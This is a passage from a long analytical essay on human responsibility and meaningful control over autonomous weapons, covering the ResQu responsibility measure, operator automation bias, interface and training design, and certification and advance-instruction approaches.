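Take a machine that advises "attack" half the time and "hold" the other half, and an operator who follows either kind of advice equally often. Her decisions are then also evenly split, so H(X) is one bit. If she follows the advice 95% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

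−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

Her share is therefore about 0.29. If she follows the advice 99% of the time, it is about 0.08.

This lets us express the effect of overload as a number. The operator with three seconds per query could spend 30 seconds checking one query in ten and accept the machine's advice on the rest. If she disagrees with the machine in a tenth of the cases she checks, she departs from its advice in only 1% of all cases, and her share is 0.08. If she had enough colleagues to check every query, the operators together would depart from its advice in 10% of cases and have a share of 0.47.

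The score also depends on which cases it includes. Software might examine 1,000 objects, discard 900 and propose attacks on the other 100, of which the operator approves 80. Her share is 1 if only the 100 proposals are counted, because the advice was always "attack" and cannot explain why she approved some and refused others. It falls to about 0.18 if all 1,000 objects are counted. An army that wanted to show that its operators were in charge could quote the first figure, even though the software had discarded 90% of the objects before any operator saw them.

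### What ResQu says about weapons

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon whose operator always makes the final decision. They assume that she is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and has some evidence of her own. Her share of the responsibility falls as the machine gets better at recognising targets and rises with her own ability. When the machine's ability to tell targets from other objects is more than twice hers, her share is below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. She follows the machine in nearly every case because that is her best choice.

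An operator should rely less on a machine whose designers had different priorities from hers. If the machine is three times as able as she is, her share is below 10% when their thresholds are similar, but 40% to 50% when they differ more than tenfold. An operator who cares much more about sparing civilians than the designers did should therefore overrule even an excellent machine fairly often.

Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. An operator may have the formal authority to decide and still contribute almost nothing to the decision, which makes her a likely moral crumple zone. An army can use the model to find out, before it fields a weapon, whether the operator will contribute so little.

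Two of their other conclusions need more caution. They find that an operator who must approve attacks and one who can only veto them may have the same share. But they acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and the difference between approval and veto matters most when the operator runs out of time.

A small share also does not mean little blame. Suppose an operator carefully checks every proposal from a very accurate machine and agrees with 99% of them. Her share is about 0.08. If she then approves an attack on a crowded school that she can see clearly on her screen, she is not 8% responsible for the deaths, because she knew what she was approving and could have refused. ResQu measures how much her decisions differ from the machine's advice over many cases, while the two conditions of responsibility concern what she could know and do in this case.

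### Students, rectangles and shares

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two experiments with students in Tel Aviv. The participants played quality inspectors who had to accept or reject items based on the length of a rectangle on the screen. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so length alone did not reliably identify a defect. A red or green square showed an automated system's conclusion. Participants gained one point for each correct decision, lost one point for rejecting an intact item, and lost two points for accepting a defective one.

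In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time. The two kinds of rectangle overlapped little for half the students, which made those students accurate inspectors, and overlapped a lot for the other half. Everyone did 100 trials with each system, and the researchers treated the first 50 mainly as practice.

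The researchers compared three figures for responsibility. Theoretical responsibility is the share a perfectly rational person would have, measured responsibility is the share calculated from what participants did, and subjective responsibility comes from a questionnaire answered on a scale of 1 to 7. The second experiment had 30 students, all of them inaccurate inspectors, and two systems with equally good detection. One system had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other's threshold was weighted so heavily toward avoiding missed defects that it showed red in 80% of trials, and about half of those red signals were false alarms.

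| Inspector and system | Theoretical | Measured | Subjective (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate inspector, inaccurate system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Inaccurate inspector, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate inspector, inaccurate system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate inspector, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: different threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

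The model predicted average responsibility well across the six conditions, with a correlation of 0.98 between theoretical and measured responsibility. The correlation between measured and subjective responsibility was 0.94. Both correlations are between six averages, so they do not show that the model can predict individual behaviour. The largest errors came from inaccurate inspectors with an accurate system and a matching threshold. These inspectors should almost always have followed the system, but they overestimated their own ability and overruled it far too often.

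How involved participants felt depended mainly on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. An army that tells its operators a system is excellent may therefore make them feel less involved, even if they overrule it as often as before.

However, the questionnaire measured perceived contribution, not guilt. Its three questions asked how far participants had used the system's advice, whether they had relied on it more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without it. A separate question asked whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Inaccurate inspectors gave this an average of 4.3 for the accurate system, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The scales are not directly comparable, but it seems possible to think that a person contributed little and is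 still responsible.

The experiment also differed greatly from controlling a network of weapons. The rectangle stayed on the screen for up to 30 seconds, participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, and no lives were at stake. An operator who has three seconds to decide and never finds out what happened to the people she approved for attack has much less chance to learn how far to trust the machine.

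### An operator who tosses a coin

The ResQu score goes up when an operator overrides the machine, whatever her reason. If she ignores her screen and tosses a coin for every decision, her score is 1, the highest possible. If she does the opposite of the machine's advice whenever a ten-sided die shows a one, her score is 0.47. An operator who studies every case and overrules a good machine only when it is wrong might score 0.08. An army that had to meet a minimum score could do so by ordering its operators to refuse some attacks at random.

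A milder version of this problem appeared in the experiments. Inaccurate inspectors with the accurate system had nearly four times the model's recommended share of influence on the result, but they would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangle and copying the red and green signals.

In the model's defence, its theoretical score assumes a rational operator, who never overrides at random. The model is also meant to measure only causal responsibility, and an operator who decides by tossing a coin does determine what happens. Douer and Meyer warn that operators who feel superfluous may interfere more than they should. These points support using the theoretical score to compare designs, but they do not make the measured score evidence that human control is meaningful. Showing this would also require knowing whether the operator's departures from the advice made the decisions more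 accurate.

A later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023), comes closer to answering the objection, although it is not written as a reply to it. It adds two measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. The other estimates how reasonable the person's choice was, given everything she knew, by comparing its expected value with that of the best available choice.

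In Douer and Meyer's example, an alarm indicates a signal, and on that evidence alone the probability of a real signal is 72%. Based only on the person's own observation, the probability is 1%, and based on both, it is 8%. She ignores the alarm, and the signal turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer calculate that she supplied 79% of the information and that her choice was completely reasonable, although it led to a loss. Judging the choice separately from its outcome guards against the hindsight bias that Hawley saw in the Patriot inquiry. A random refusal to follow good advice would usually score near zero.

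The reasonableness score depends on the units used to count gains and losses. In one of the paper's near-ties, the slightly worse choice scores 78%. Multiplying every gain and loss by ten would lower that score to about 9%, although the decision would be the same. There is no natural unit when the losses include human lives, so a court should not treat such a percentage as a measurement of fault.

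*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead grades blame by comparing how an action and an alternative would each have changed the probability of an unwanted outcome, taking into account what each party could know. By this standard, the coin-tosser is not less to blame simply because she acts independently of the advice. Her random choices increase her blame if they make wrongful attacks more likely than following the advice would have.

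Comparing actions in this way also helps with cases the reasonableness score misses, because that score starts from the information the operator had when she decided. An operator who never opened the video and approved the attack on the machine's label alone could receive a perfect score, because the label was all she knew. That may be fair if she had three seconds to decide. If she had thirty, the action to judge is her failure to open the video, and it should be compared with what she would have seen if she had opened it.

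## Redesigning the interface: displays, explanations and training

An operator with thirty seconds to decide is more likely to open the video if her console makes it easy to find and gives her a reason to look. Engineers have proposed many changes to consoles and operator training, hoping that supervisors will catch more of a machine's mistakes. Some of these changes would give the operator knowledge or control she now lacks, while others would mainly help an investigator afterwards.

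### What the operator must be able to do

Puscas adopts three requirements from research on robots that work with people. The operator must be able to see what the system is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability). An interface can meet one requirement but not another. In the F/A-18 case, the Patriot director could influence his batteries but did not anticipate what they would do.

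Greater autonomy makes all three harder to provide. The weapon has more modes and makes more choices, so there is more to show, and the operator gets less practice at stepping in. Puscas describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over. Suppose engineers cut a weapon's errors from ten in a thousand attacks to five, but its operators relax and catch only one error in five instead of one in two. Four mistaken attacks then get through instead of five, so most of the benefit is lost.

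Puscas warns that designers could read the US directive's call for "readily understandable" interfaces as a demand for simple screens. Colours and font sizes matter, but one expert she interviewed said they were "not the place to start", and many engineers who study human thinking believe that a tidy screen only hides a system's complexity from its users. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen was easy to understand, but it wrongly identified the Tornado as a missile.

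### Displays and alerts

A good display reduces the mental work an operator has to do. On the Vincennes, an arrow beside the altitude would have shown whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. For autonomous systems, Puscas reports that engineers also want the screen to show which mode the automation is in, the conditions in which it is reliable, and how to switch to manual control. An operator can take in an arrow or a banner at a glance, but someone has to predict which cues she will need, and each one added leaves her less attention for the others.

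None of this helps if the operator has stopped looking. A British Ministry of Defence research centre has suggested giving operators things to search for, such as defined objects or anomalies, because searching keeps the mind engaged. Other designers would prompt operators to check the system's status. Mica Endsley told Puscas that operators stay alert only if they have meaningful tasks. An invented task could even do harm by drawing the operator's eyes away from the aircraft she is supposed to watch.

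Tesla has already tried prompts on a large scale. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the company recalled two million cars in December 2023 to change the software of their steering system. The update made the alerts more prominent and suspended the system for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It is unclear whether this worked, and four months later the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. Still, the suspension affects the right person, since an inattentive driver loses the automation and has to steer. The equivalent for a Patriot battery would be to leave automatic mode when nobody is watching, which would make the battery slower to respond to a real missile.

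Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Although they received a stall warning, so many other warnings came at once that they had great difficulty recognising what was happening. An air-defence console that raised an alarm at every doubtful classification could overwhelm its crew in the same way.

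### Designing for a user or for a team

Before the 1980s, a console typically showed what its engineers considered relevant. In human-centred design, designers instead watch the users work, let them try an early version, and revise it repeatedly. Drone operators on reconnaissance missions, for example, wanted to "fly the camera", choosing where it pointed without managing the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, so designers concentrated on interfaces without those controls. The weakness of this method is that operators' preferences come mostly from ordinary missions, so designers may leave out a control that operators rarely miss but need when the automation fails.

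Interaction-centred design, which developed from about 2010, treats the person and the machine as contributors to one task and focuses on their interaction. The screen might show "I need input" when the software cannot classify an object, so that the operator does not have to discover the problem herself. The display might also adapt as she and the software learn. Some researchers propose monitoring her eye movements or other physical signs to estimate her workload, though Puscas describes military work of this kind as largely exploratory.

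A screen that keeps changing is harder to learn, but monitoring the operator carries a more serious risk. Puscas reports proposals for software that would check that an operator's commands are consistent and unaffected by stress. If the software can disregard an operator's veto because her pulse is high, it takes away her power to veto, even though a frightened operator may be right.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) offers a more concrete way to divide the work. It uses "team design patterns", reusable descriptions of who does what and when a task passes from one team member to another. Under the paper's definition of meaningful human control, people make every decision that affects human values such as life or privacy, though a machine may carry out those decisions.

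Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a drone surveying an area by itself at low altitude when civilians come into view. Staying low allows a thorough inspection, while climbing protects the civilians' privacy. In one pattern, the operator watches the drone, takes over when she notices the civilians and chooses the height. In another, she sets a rule before the mission that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows it. A combined pattern lets her set the rule beforehand and reconsider it when she sees the situation. They also describe software that only recognises a morally sensitive situation and leaves the decision to her.

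Taking over works only if the operator is watching at the right moment. Software that detects civilians means she doesn't have to watch constantly, but if it overlooks them, she receives no request and may assume that nobody is there. The combined pattern is safer as long as the drone follows the rule until she changes it, because a distracted operator then loses only some detail in the pictures. For an armed drone, a similar rule would be to hold fire wherever civilians might be present until someone decides otherwise. That could lead to deaths if the drone was protecting troops under attack, so choosing the rule is a moral decision.

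Van Diggelen and colleagues also had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot. Some said they valued control but did not want to have to approve many of the robot's actions to get it. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. This suggests that a better view of the machine could help operators more than extra approvals would. However, the trial was small, and it recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had without testing whether they would catch a mistake.

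### Showing uncertainty and reasons

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people. Puscas distinguishes explanations, which account for an output after it has been produced, from transparent displays, which show what the system is doing at the time. LIME, a popular explanation method, changes the input slightly, records how the output changes, and lists how much each feature contributed. For a radar track, the list might show that speed counted heavily towards "missile" and the lack of an identification reply somewhat less. LIME is sometimes unreliable, and Puscas notes that most tools of this kind make sense mainly to specialists.

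A display could give the probability that an object is a legitimate target, such as 87%. Puscas doubts that this helps. The operator still doesn't know whether 87% is enough, what the other 13% consists of, or whether she would have decided differently if the screen had shown "13% uncertain". The figure may also be wrong for the place where she is using it. Suppose the software's figures were accurate in tests where half the objects were missiles. Evidence that made a missile 87% likely there favours "missile" by 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. If only one object in ten is a missile where the battery now stands, the odds before looking at the evidence are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 6.7 gives about 0.74 to 1, a probability of about 43%, so the same radar return is now more likely to be something else.

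Puscas cites studies in which people performed better when they had information about a system's uncertainty, including when they had to take over from it. The information is most useful when it points to something the operator can do. From a message such as "Identification codes not loaded", she can see why the system's label is doubtful and whom to call, which she can't learn from a confidence percentage.

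### What an explanation costs

An explanation gives the operator more to read when she may already be short of time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people took to reconsider a decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. Highlighting the important features multiplied the time by 1.9, a bar chart by 3.2 and a written explanation by 4. At that rate, an operator who needs three seconds to consider an unexplained recommendation would need twelve with a written explanation, which is longer than the ten seconds a Patriot battery allows for a veto. People also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice, so an operator who makes the same mistake as the machine would probably spend little time reconsidering it.

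Text explanations can be quick to use. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tested several types of explanation for cybersecurity alerts. Plain-language explanations led to the fastest decisions, but novices tended to trust them too much. Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for the AI to reach another conclusion, improved accuracy but took longer and imposed the heaviest workload of any type.

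An explanation can also lead people to trust an answer more than they should. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led from the US Army's research laboratory, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to judge from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

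The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase in the explanation groups came from cases where the AI was wrong. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive slowed people down but did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

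Marusich and colleagues set no deadline, and neither their experiment nor the comparison of highlights, charts and text involved weapons. The two studies show how much time explanations add, but not how people use them in combat. Marusich and colleagues' figures understate the added time, because they started timing only after the explanation had finished appearing word by word. At the average speed they used, an eighty-word explanation would take five seconds to appear, which is half of a ten-second veto window.

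The participants in the Israeli experiments, by contrast, became more thoughtful when they had explanations. Perhaps those explanations gave them new facts to judge, whereas Marusich and colleagues' participants already had the facts, so the explanations only added an argument for a conclusion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that explanations also had mixed effects in earlier research on medical decisions, reducing over-reliance in some studies and increasing it in others. An army should therefore test any explanation on wrong recommendations as well as right ones, because if it tested only right ones, any increase in acceptance would look like success.

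### Training for the machine's mistakes

Hawley concluded from his work on Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Puscas wants training to give operators an accurate picture of what the system can do, where it is weakest and how it behaves in different surroundings. Operators also need refresher courses when the system changes, because otherwise they treat a new console as if it were the old one. Studies of automated driving found a particular danger in cars between partial and high automation, where drivers crashed because they thought the car was handling more than it was.

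Operators will rarely see a reliable machine fail in training unless instructors stage the failure. If a system misclassifies one object in a thousand, a trainee who handles a hundred objects has about a one in ten chance of seeing a mistake. Instructors can insert false tracks and wrong labels, but if they insert too many, crews may learn to distrust correct warnings. Instructors should therefore tell crews how often such errors happen in service. Patriot crews in 2003 had not practised with these errors or been told how often they occurred.

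Kahn and colleagues' study of accidents compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, which has very similar automatic functions. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained crews in fixed drills. The Navy had several sailors identify each track and warned them in a 1991 manual that the identification equipment might be faulty. The comparison cannot show that the Navy's approach is better, though it seems so, because the two services fight in different surroundings and a Navy crew shot down Flight 655.

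Training has limits that better courses will not remove. If a weapon keeps learning after delivery, the version the crew practised on may differ from the one they use in battle. Even well-chosen, well-trained people make more errors the longer they spend on repetitive supervision, so an army also has to shorten shifts or change the job.

### Pauses, written reasons and logs

A console can make the operator think before she accepts advice, by delaying the recommendation or by asking for her own answer first, as the researchers did with the cadets at West Point. In its review of earlier research, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* warns that this can make people accept less of a machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly found that people who deliberated longer resisted wrong advice better but also rejected more correct advice. That result is only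 an association, since people may take longer when they already distrust the machine.

Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, 90 of them correct, and a pause lowers the acceptance rate from 90% to 80% for correct proposals and from 40% to 30% for wrong ones. The pause then prevents one wrongful strike and nine justified ones. That is probably worthwhile for planned attacks on homes, where the army can usually return to a target later, but it would be terrible for a battery defending a city against missiles.

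Requiring an officer to write down her reasons should make her look for a fact that supports her decision. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from studies in which people who expected to justify their decisions checked an automated aid more carefully. Writing reasons takes time, and a busy officer can paste the same sentence into every file. A form would be harder to complete thoughtlessly if it required information the software had not supplied, such as the date of the latest satellite image and who had examined it. Having to enter those details at Minab might have revealed that the images were old.

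A log of what was on the operator's screen would help investigators judge her fairly, though it would not change what she knew or could do at the time. Investigators of Flight 655 had no such record for the key officers, which made fair judgment harder. A useful log would record each label and when it changed, the mode, the files the operator opened, and the seconds remaining when she acted. It could be used to clear her as easily as to convict her, provided that the army does not control who reads it. Even a perfect log would show only what was on the screen, which may not be what she was looking at.

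The 2012 version of the US directive, which Puscas quotes, required interfaces to give "traceable" feedback on the system's status. The current version instead requires "transparent" feedback, which a display can give without keeping any record.

### Ten seconds at one screen

Suppose a battery is in automatic mode and will fire in ten seconds at what its screen shows as an anti-radiation missile. The object is a friendly jet descending to land. As with the Tornado, the jet's encrypted identification has failed and the battery lacks the simpler codes. A radio call to a neighbouring unit would identify the jet but would take thirty seconds.

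| Change | Effect for this operator | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow showing descent | Adds little knowledge | An attacking missile also descends |
| Friendly landing routes on the map | Restores knowledge | Out-of-date routes would mislead her |
| Banner showing the mode and countdown | Restores knowledge of what the battery will do | She may stop noticing it |
| "Identification codes not loaded" | Restores knowledge | Helps only if she can act on it |
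| Paragraph defending the "missile" label | Adds little knowledge | Uses up her time and may raise trust in a wrong label |
| Practice with false tracks | Restores knowledge of the system's limits | Too much may breed distrust |
| Five-second pause before the veto key works | Takes control away | Halves the time for a veto |
| Key that suspends the launch for thirty seconds | Restores control | Gives a real missile thirty more seconds |
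| Typed reason for each decision | Makes blame easier to assign | She has no time to type |
| Log of the screen and her commands | Makes blame easier to assign | Comes too late to save the jet |

The arrow that could have saved Flight 655 is of little use here, so designers cannot assume that the remedy for one accident will work for the next. The effect of a pause also depends on what it stops. If the weapon needs approval to fire, making the operator wait gives her time to think. If the weapon will fire unless the operator intervenes, the pause has to stop the weapon, because delaying her leaves less time to intervene.

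The warning about the codes and the key that suspends the launch work best together. The warning shows the operator that a friendly jet might have been unable to identify itself, which gives her a reason to doubt the label and suspend the launch. The key then gives her thirty seconds to make the call. The delay is dangerous if the target really is a missile, because one flying at 900 metres per second would come 27 kilometres closer in that time. An army could reasonably accept that risk when many friendly aircraft are flying and missiles are rare, and refuse it during a heavy missile attack.

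Puscas worries that a fully transparent AI could place the whole burden of an error on the operator, because nobody can hold the machine accountable. Transparency would justify this only if the operator also had the time and power to act on what she saw. If she had the warning and the key, and let the battery fire without calling anyone, she would be much harder to excuse than the crew that shot down the Tornado. If she had only the warning, it would mostly serve as evidence against her, and the people who added it without giving her any way to act on it would deserve more of the blame.

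## Control exercised before launch: design, certification and advance instructions

A warning and a key that suspends the launch help an operator who has a few seconds to spare, but not one whose weapon has flown out of radio range or who faces a missile eight seconds away. If nobody can decide well at that point, people have to exercise control earlier, while they design the weapon, test it and write its instructions. They then have months to decide, but they do not know the situation in which the weapon will attack.

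Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering weapon, can circle over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars and attack one without further human action. Even a commander who spent a week choosing the area and the hours could not know at launch whether the enemy would park a mobile radar beside a hospital six hours later.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a human in the loop is not enough for control. That person may be able to affect only an unimportant part of the process, or may press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even if her decision makes a difference, she may be unable to respond well under the circumstances or may misjudge what the system can do. Declaring her responsible does not help, because criminal courts usually require knowledge and intention, and it would be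 unfair to convict her without them.

Their account adapts "guidance control" from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control over an action if it results from her own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons, so that a good enough reason against the action could have changed what she did. Someone who fires a weapon under hypnosis lacks it. Guidance control does not require a decision to be free of ordinary causes, so on this view handing part of a task to a machine does not in itself remove human responsibility.

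Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put two conditions on an autonomous system. Under the tracking condition, it must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains that this depends more on whether the system's behaviour changes when its controllers' reasons call for a change than on whether anyone is steering it. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands the system and the moral stakes, and who accepts responsibility for it.

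Whether the radar-hunting weapon passes the tracking test depends on where it is used. The commander wants to destroy air-defence radars, and the weapon responds to that reason because it homes in on their signals. He also has a strong reason not to hit a radar beside a hospital, but the hospital doesn't change the signals, so the weapon attacks anyway. This defect does no harm over an empty desert, where the second reason never arises.

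Tracing can fail because different people hold different parts of the necessary knowledge. Suppose an engineer knows that the weapon cannot recognise a hospital but not where it will fly, while the commander knows the town but believes that the weapon avoids buildings. Nobody understands what is likely to happen, so nobody meets the tracing condition. If the engineer briefs the commander and the commander still launches the weapon, the attack is traceable to the commander. Knowledge was similarly divided at Minab, where the targeting database did not include what an analyst had noted about the school site.

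The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conclusion that autonomous weapons fail the tracking test because they can neither follow the reasoning that international law requires nor adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood thinks the test is too strict. In his example, a man who sets his office thermostat controls the temperature, even though the thermostat cannot respond to a visiting colleague's tendency to fall ill in the cold. If the man forgets about the colleague, he still has control but has used it badly. Wood would say the same of someone who fires blindly into the air.

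He is right about blame. A commander who knowingly sends the radar-hunting weapon over a town is responsible because he knows it will ignore the hospital. But control over weapons is also supposed to prevent wrongful deaths, and the people below the man who fires into the air care whether he controls where the bullets land. Tracking is therefore more useful for deciding whether to use a weapon in a given place, and tracing for deciding who is responsible afterwards.

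### Three roles for the human

Some supporters of meaningful human control define it by its purposes and give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", she prevents a malfunction or misidentification from becoming an attack on civilians. Image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would be unlikely to make. As an "accountability attractor", she has enough control for a court to convict her justly if the weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a decision to take life comes from someone capable of moral decisions.

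The second name is unfortunate because a moral crumple zone also attracts accountability, whereas this role requires someone who actually had the knowledge and control that a conviction presupposes. The third role is harder to define. The commander of the radar-hunting weapon decides that radar crews in a certain area may die, but he does not decide about any particular crew. An artillery officer who shells a position does not decide about particular soldiers either, so the role must allow some decisions about categories of people if it is to include artillery.

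Once the loitering weapon is out of contact, nobody can act as a fail-safe, though the commander may still fill the other two roles. A missile-defence battery with a veto raises different problems, so the same writers reject any single standard for all weapons. A rule that approval at the planning stage is enough, which the Dutch government has favoured, would permit the nine-hour flight over a town. Hardly anyone wants to ban Israel's Iron Dome and similar defences against rockets and shells, but a rule that a human must control each individual attack would forbid them. If a veto were enough for every weapon, armed forces could build attack drones that act so fast that their supervisors only appear to be in control.

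They propose five levels of control instead.

| Level | Division of work | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Everywhere, as the default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | Targets chosen during planning, or places without civilians |
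| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a human can veto | Defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks under instructions fixed beforehand | Only if the time and area are so narrow that the choice of target is really a human's |

Levels 3 to 5 would be exceptions that states would have to agree on after considering what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. The loitering weapon would need level 1 or 2, since long flights make its behaviour harder to predict. The Royal Air Force sought similar human control for the war in Afghanistan. Its Brimstone missile could search for targets by itself within a set area, but this did not fit the rules of engagement there, so in 2007 the air force asked for a version that let a person select the target.

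The levels describe who has authority, not how well that person can use it. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was operating at level 4, as the table allows, because it was defending itself against what its crew took for a missile. The reviewers of Lavender's targets were formally at level 3. Supporters of the scheme therefore also require training and displays that operators can understand. Without these, the human at any level might not fill any of the three roles.

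### Limits on where, when and what

Wood thinks that people can meaningfully control even a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon applies its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them, and argues that the policy loop is the one that matters. Hardware sets the first limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The commander then chooses the area, the hours, the sensors and the confidence level the software must reach before the weapon attacks, and can also load a list of markings that rule out an attack.

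Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar profile, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so the commander should keep it away from building sites and farms, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. Wood adds that more kinds of sensor make identification more reliable. If two sensors each mistake one bulldozer in ten for a tank, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one in a hundred. But a bulldozer's noise and ground vibration both come largely from its heavy machinery, so the sensors that detect them will often be wrong together.

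Circumstances may also change after the commander sets the limits. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2021) compares two archers. The expert feels the wind change and shoots during a lull, while the novice shoots rashly and misses. Only the expert has meaningful control, but even she cannot guide the arrow once it leaves the bow. The longer it flies, the more can happen that she did not foresee.

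Wood replies that circumstances can change while a bullet is in the air, and that nobody ever fully controls an outcome. That is true, but the radar-hunting weapon flies for nine hours, compared with a second or so for a bullet. Suppose each ten minutes of flight carries a 1% chance of a change that would make the attack wrongful. The chance of at least one such change is then about 3% over half an hour and 42% over nine hours. A commander who allows the full nine hours cannot call such a change unforeseeable, and he could have greatly reduced the risk by launching later or setting a shorter flight.

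The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a stricter test. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen in those situations without the order. In the desert, the commander controls whether the weapon destroys a radar without killing civilians. In the town, where a radar may stand beside a hospital, his order produces that outcome in only some of these situations, so he does not control the outcome, though he still controls whether to take the risk.

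Devitt also imagines a weapon that could break off its attack when a child walks into the target building, and asks whether it would still be under human control. By the tracking test, it would be under better control than an arrow, because its behaviour would change for a reason its users care about. Its designers would have to make it recognise children reliably, which is much harder than finding a radar signal.

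### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood calls a weapon used within such limits a "will-extending" system. If a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and sends a weapon that he knows can do this, each attack carries out his decision. A "will-offloading" system instead leads people to hand their decisions to it. Wood's main example is decision-support software that recommends a target before an officer has thought about the case. If she comes to trust the software more than her own judgment, she becomes what Wood calls a "cog in a machine", even though no strike can happen without her.

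This reverses the usual ranking, in which a human in the loop has more control than one out of the loop. It also fits the case of the reviewer in Gaza who thought he added nothing. A commander who plans a strike by an autonomous weapon, by contrast, may think carefully about every part of it.

However, the same software can carry out one person's decision and replace another person's judgment. The commander who set Lavender's threshold chose how many targets he wanted and got them, while the reviewers below him stopped judging. Wood considers a similar objection and answers that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas users of decision-support software get involved only after the software has produced a result. A careful commander does think the engagement through, but a careless one can accept a weapon's factory settings as readily as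 a reviewer accepts a name. Wood assumes that commanders are competent and act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. An investigator could not assume any of this and would have to find out what each person had considered.

### Certifying the target and the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Her paper *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) compares two accidents. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter, but the colleague talking to the pilots did not know this. In 1999, a satellite-guided American bomb hit the Chinese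 embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The planners had meant to bomb a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates.

The F-15 pilots had to identify a moving target under time pressure, which Cummings thinks people do badly and current software does worse. The embassy was a fixed target that a team could examine for days, and the bomber's pilot was too busy flying to correct their mistake. She concludes that for fixed targets, the most meaningful control lies in the final approval. The F-15 case supports her less than the embassy case, because the pilots lacked information that another American had, and an autonomous weapon without it might have made the same mistake.

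Cummings would require certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. At the design layer, tests must show that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk missile meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, and that weapons relying on machine-learned vision do not. If such a weapon ever met the standard, she believes armed forces would be obliged to use it.

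At Minab, however, the Tomahawks' precision could not make up for an outdated database entry. Cummings admits that people make mistakes at the strategic layer, but considers the line of accountability there "quite clear". For Minab that line is hard to trace, because people in several offices contributed to the mistake.

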